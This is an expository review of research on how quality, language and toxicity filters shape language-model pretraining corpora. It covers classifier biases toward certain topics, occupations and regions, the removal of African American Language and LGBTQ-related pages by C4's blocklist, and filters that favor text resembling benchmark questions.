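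The experiments support this. The researchers trained models on web text selected with several reference sets. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on school science questions. With two of the reference sets, however, models trained on the most strictly selected text predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. Those models improved only on the part of the reference set that least resembled the ordinary web. The researchers conclude that filtering helps by removing bad text, "not only imitating" good text.

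They also found that a classifier can learn irrelevant features. Documents in one reference set, OpenOrca, were shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier gave short pages higher scores. This stopped only when the researchers gave it ordinary web examples of similar length. A classifier trained on another reference set, KnowledgePile, had no such bias, and the replica of GPT-3's filter gave longer school articles higher scores. Because changing the reference corpus can reverse the effect of length, length itself can hardly be a mark of quality.

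Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a criterion to test whether classifier scores capture quality in a more general sense. If one body of text is better than another, a model trained on the better text should predict even the worse text at least as well as a model trained on the worse text. The better text mostly met this criterion when they created the worse text by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked text by classifier score. No reference set was best for every task, and they write that "quality is not a universal property".

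The models were small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, but the results support a middle position. Some differences in quality, such as that between ordinary and scrambled text, don't depend on anyone's taste in prose, while a classifier's ranking of readable pages reflects a narrower standard.

### Text that resembles the tests

If performance on tests defines quality, the choice of tests matters a great deal. In *Gaperon*, their report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 35 questions and answers from three common tests into 99,965 web documents and had four quality classifiers rank the whole set. The classifiers known to produce better models from the same amount of text generally ranked the test items higher. The *DataComp-LM* classifier placed every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%.

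Test questions often leak onto the web. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages and every leaked question survives, those questions become 20 times as common in the training text. A model could then score well partly by remembering answers. Li and colleagues checked for this by removing text that matched questions from MMLU or HellaSwag and retraining. The scores didn't fall, so copied questions probably don't explain their results on those two tests. But the check didn't remove pages that merely resembled test questions, such as a short question followed by an answer and a brief explanation. Godey and colleagues suggest that the classifier rates this format highly because its examples of good text were full of it.

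Their own classifier used a different standard. They had a language model label 500,000 documents for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness, and trained the classifier on those labels. A language model acting as judge tended to prefer text from one version of the resulting models to text from competitors, but the models did worse than most rivals on standard tests. It is unclear whether the filter caused the lower scores. In a small preliminary experiment, it did about as well as a leading educational filter on five tests. The researchers also list other decisions that may have hurt the final models, although they doubt these mattered much. Still, the results show that how a model compares with its rivals can depend on whether developers measure test answers or fluent writing.

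The performance standard is useful but not neutral, because instead of deciding which writing is good, someone still has to choose the tests. A high score on exam questions, for example, does not show that a model can understand a rural school's newsletter.

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that quality is a measurable density of information and logical coherence rather than something subjective. If so, a classifier should recognize it in languages it wasn't trained on. They trained a classifier on Nordic languages and used it to select French web pages. A language model trained on those pages scored slightly higher on average than one trained on pages selected by a classifier trained on French.

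This is evidence that something carries over between languages, but the researchers acknowledge that it could be formatting instead of meaning. Their examples of good text also included translated MMLU questions and Include, a multilingual set of test questions, and their Chinese and Spanish tests included versions of both, so their results can't separate general quality from resemblance to exams. Researchers are still developing classifier filtering, and are now extending it to languages with too little good text to train a classifier of their own.

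### Models assembled from parts

In his 2024 thesis, Gururangan responds to the problem by changing how developers build models. He presents the filter study as evidence that no corpus, however large, can represent every kind of language a model may have to process. He argues that users, "not model designers", should decide what text a model covers. This is practical only if users can change a trained model's coverage with little compute.

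Ordinary training makes this difficult because every document can affect every part of the model. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) instead describes training a separate language model, called an expert, on each domain, such as scientific or legal text. Because the experts share no parameters, developers can add or remove one without retraining the others. They can also average the experts into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

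That method needs text with known domains, and most web pages have no such labels. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, removed this requirement. Their method has three steps:

1. A program sorts the corpus into clusters of related documents.
2. Developers train one expert on each cluster. The experts don't need to communicate, so different groups can train them at different times.
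3. When someone uses the model, the program selects the experts most relevant to the text and combines their predictions.

Suppose the program gives one expert a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3, and their estimates of the chance of a certain next word are 20% and 5%. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%, or 15.5%.

Gururangan compared a single model with a set of 16 experts, both trained on 168 billion tokens of web text from the corpus C4. The experts were more accurate than the single model on all six classification tasks when four or all 16 contributed. Using only the most relevant expert was also usually more accurate, and took no more compute to run than the single model.

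The thesis also includes tests of adding and removing experts in an earlier design, where the experts are parts of one model. Adapting all of an ordinary model to a new domain made it worse at predicting text from its original domains, while adding an expert avoided this. Removing an expert made the model worse at predicting text from that expert's domain, almost as if it had never been trained on such text. Removing experts could help people who want to withdraw their writing, one of the uses Gururangan proposes for future work.

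These methods give users more control over the choice of text, but they don't make the choice neutral. Someone still has to supply the text for each expert, and clustering can only sort pages that are already in the corpus. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl, so a kind of writing that its filters removed would have no expert until someone collected that text and trained one.

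## What other filters remove, and whose text it is

The school newspaper study tested one filter on writing by American teenagers. Later audits cover more filters and many more kinds of writer. In these audits, the filters strongly favor some topics, show a weak link with social status, and give lower scores to English pages from Asia and to text that resembles African American Language (AAL).

### Learning about authors from their own websites

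Many websites have an "about" page describing the person or organization behind them. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected these pages from 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl and paired each with another page chosen at random from the same site. They took information about the author from the first page and ran the filters on the second. They recorded four things:

- **Topic.** A program sorted the "about" pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary, such as law, religion or real estate.
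- **Individual or organization.** Web addresses containing "about-me" or "about-us" settled some cases, and a classifier that counted pronouns and people's names sorted the rest. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organizations.
- **Social role.** The team labeled 1,000 sentences by hand and used them to train and test a version of RoBERTa that picks out what people call themselves, such as "teacher" or "mother". They first gave the model extra pretraining on "about" pages, the method Gururangan had tested in 2020.
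- **Place.** Another program matched place names to countries and chose the country each page mentioned most. In a check of 200 pages, about 79% of the sites with an identified country really came from or were based in the one chosen.

The team tested ten filters. Four identified language, and one was a set of rules about things like length and repetition, taken from DeepMind's model Gopher. The other five scored quality. They were the replica of GPT-3's filter, three classifiers of the same design with different reference corpora, and a model trained on Wikipedia that measured each page's perplexity.

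Developers set their cutoffs in different places, so Lucy and colleagues simulated two extremes. In the strict scenario, a filter keeps only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, which shows whose pages it scores highest. In the lenient one, it removes only the 10% with the lowest scores, which shows whose pages it removes first. The Gopher rules don't produce a score, so the team applied them with their published cutoffs. Two language filters gave so many pages the same score that the team had to remove 5.2% and 8.7% of pages instead of the lowest 10%.

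### Topic, occupation and status

The table shows the social roles that fared best and worst under the four quality classifiers. If a role made no difference, each figure would be about 10%.

| Reference corpus | Kept most often in the strict scenario | Removed most often in the lenient scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (GPT-3 replica) | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
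| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

These preferences largely follow the subject matter of the reference corpus. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about software, and Wikipedia has many articles on the arts and sciences. Wording also seems to affect the scores. If a filter favored a role, pages with more of that role's typical vocabulary usually scored even higher, but for the lowest-scoring roles such words made no difference or lowered the score.

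Status also had a small effect. Under all five quality models, pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the variation between occupations. Salary was significantly related to only two of the ten filters. Both measures are from the United States, although the websites are from all over the world.

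Individuals' pages did better than organizations' pages, though the team had expected the reverse because organizations can afford editors. In the strict scenario, the GPT-3 replica kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organizations' pages. Many organizations' pages were short, repetitive product listings. Individuals still did better under nearly all the filters when the team compared sites on the same topic. This counts against the simple view that filters reward professional, edited prose.

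Lucy and colleagues then used regression to compare the characteristics. With other factors equal, the GPT-3 replica's scores for its most and least favored topics, news media and cleaning or repair services, differed by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for its most and least favored continents. Pages from the five core English-speaking countries, including the United States and Britain, scored slightly lower than comparable pages from elsewhere. Together, the measured characteristics, including page length, explained 12% of the variation in scores.

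*AboutMe* has no data on local education or on whether an author lives in a rural area, so it cannot show how much of the gap between schools in the 2022 study came from topic. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites *AboutMe* for the claim that quality filters often exclude both communities and topics, though the evidence is much stronger for topics than for communities.

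### English pages from Asia

Place mattered more for the language filters. In the lenient scenario, one of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Topic explains some of this gap, since 29% of Eastern Asian sites were in a low-scoring group about industrial equipment. But even with topic and length held constant, all four language filters gave Asian pages the lowest scores of any continent.

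Lucy and colleagues read the paragraphs that the filters had marked as not English and found two reasons for the label. Some paragraphs were in English but full of product, personal or place names from other languages. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or repeated its content in translation. Rejecting a half-Chinese page is roughly what a filter's developers intended, but it also removes the English half. The study probably understates such losses, because the team included only pages that a commonly used language filter had scored above 0.5 for English.

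The team found no significant relationship between a country's gross domestic product and its scores. Three filters showed weak correlations, but these disappeared without China, which has a very large economy and often had the lowest scores. The comparison is a weak test of whether filters favor rich countries, because the team used total output, which depends on population as well as wealth. It also doesn't measure differences between rich and poor areas within a country, which the school study examined.

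### African American Language in training corpora

Lucy and colleagues did not study race, since few people state it on an "about" page and guessing would cause errors. *Data Caricatures*, a paper by researchers at Columbia and three other American universities, searched 12 open corpora for AAL itself, using a classifier that earlier researchers had trained on tweets and census data. The paper counted the documents for which the classifier rated AAL the most likely variety of English.

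The classifier labeled 0.007% of documents as AAL in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's LLaMA. The share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000, in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only educational pages. It was highest, at 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection. This pattern suggests that filtering removes AAL, but the corpora also differ in their sources.

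The classifier is a serious weakness. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or computational linguistics judged 1,054 texts from C4. The classifier was least reliable when it gave a probability above 0.9. The annotators found AAL features in only 23% of those texts, compared with 45% of the texts it had rated between 0.5 and 0.6. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true shares of AAL could therefore be even lower than reported. However, the annotators read only texts that the classifier had flagged, so their judgments don't measure how much AAL it missed.

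The team also ran 16 filters on RedPajama-v2 texts. Half the texts were labeled AAL and half White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans and often found on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the AAL texts. They included language and toxicity filters as well as quality filters.

Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference corpus. Wikipedia's editors are a narrow group, so these exceptions don't fit the idea that a filter simply reflects the preferences of the people who wrote its reference text. Other filters that relied partly on Wikipedia were among the 13, so the reference corpus alone doesn't determine the result.

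The test material is one possible explanation. The researchers used texts that the classifier had scored at 0.8 or higher for AAL, but annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of such texts in C4 as AAL. If many of the texts were really lists of musicians, a Wikipedia classifier might well give them high scores, as the one in *AboutMe* did for pages about music. The AAL texts were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters are more likely to keep longer pages. The result for 13 filters is therefore suggestive, but not a clean measurement of how they treat AAL.

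### Why more AAL text isn't always better

The AAL that does reach a corpus may represent its speakers badly. About 12% of the C4 documents labeled AAL shared a string of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk to a chatbot the way a rapper performs. The annotators judged 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to have a human author, and the rest included social media posts by companies imitating AAL.

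The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the AAL texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes. That figure is unreliable because their agreement on this question was no better than chance. They agreed much more on whether a text came from a native speaker.

Simply collecting more text with AAL features could therefore teach a model a caricature of AAL. *Data Caricatures* recommends involving AAL speakers in choosing sources, and distinguishes understanding AAL from producing it. It cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English. A model might need good examples of AAL to understand its users even if they don't want it to write in AAL.

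The researchers also ran the filters on AAL from known sources, and 11 of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of spoken dialogue than tweets or lyrics. But such transcripts are scarce online, so a developer who wants natural AAL may have to look beyond Common Crawl, even with a good filter.

### Removing pages by single words

The clearest case of a filter removing AAL is a much cruder one, used to build C4. Its developers discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The list includes "sex" as well as slurs, and the filter ignores context.

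In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this step, so they could see what the list had removed. The list had cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. The team grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

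Using the same tweet-trained classifier as *Data Caricatures*, the team found that the list removed 42% of documents labeled AAL and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English. The counts in *Data Caricatures* imply a similar loss of 37% for AAL. Because the classifier often mislabels web pages, these figures are best read as rates for text with vocabulary typical of AAL tweets. The gap is still large, and it arises because the list contains a reclaimed slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without offense.

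The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most pages in the sample were therefore the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but the researchers still advised developers not to use blocklists on web text because they thought the loss of harmless pages was too serious.

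### Quality filters and toxic text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested whether quality filters remove abusive text along with other bad writing, which would make a blocklist unnecessary. They used English pages from Common Crawl to compare two quality classifiers, one based on Wikipedia and one on OpenWebText, with two word lists and three toxicity classifiers.

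The quality classifiers kept toxic sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that at least one harm filter had flagged. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones. "Toxic" here means only that a harm filter flagged the sentence, so some of these sentences may have been harmless.

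The harm filters also flagged different text, so a developer who picks one is also choosing which kind of harm to remove. C4's blocklist mostly caught sexual words, while the second list, drawn from the hate speech database Hatebase, mostly caught racist and misogynistic terms. The classifier used for *The Pile* flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by the toxicity classifier for Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models.

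To see which groups the filters affected most, Stranisci and Hardmeier identified named people in the text and looked up their gender and origin. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Postcolonial" is the paper's term for its non-Western group, which includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
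|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Wikipedia quality classifier | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| OpenWebText quality classifier | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The two harm filters removed more mentions of women, while the two quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. Pornography explains part of the harm filters' result, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed. These figures describe the people a page mentions, not its author, so a filter could remove a lot of writing about women but little by women, or the reverse.

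### Audits from 2026

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four harm filters. C4's blocklist flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. Dolma's classifier showed almost no gaps between these groups, so a filter can remove harmful text with almost none of this bias.

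The researchers calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The percentages therefore show which filter flagged a group's mentions, not how often filtering would remove such mentions from a whole corpus.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on, so the figure isn't a general error rate. But the students' reasons show what a filter can miss. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence describing how to examine a wart, which one student wanted to keep because people with the condition would otherwise lose health information.

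*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a mainly Dutch collection, warns that a language filter may score dialects as less Dutch and so be more likely to remove them. The developers read examples near each cutoff and adjust the thresholds for different sources, which is a practical way to catch such losses before training.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that extending an English classifier to other languages doesn't in itself add regional or cultural bias if the original classifier and the model that represents the text are unbiased. That condition is hard to meet, since every English quality classifier in *AboutMe* clearly favored some topics and occupations over others. A developer who extends such a classifier could carry those preferences into many more languages.
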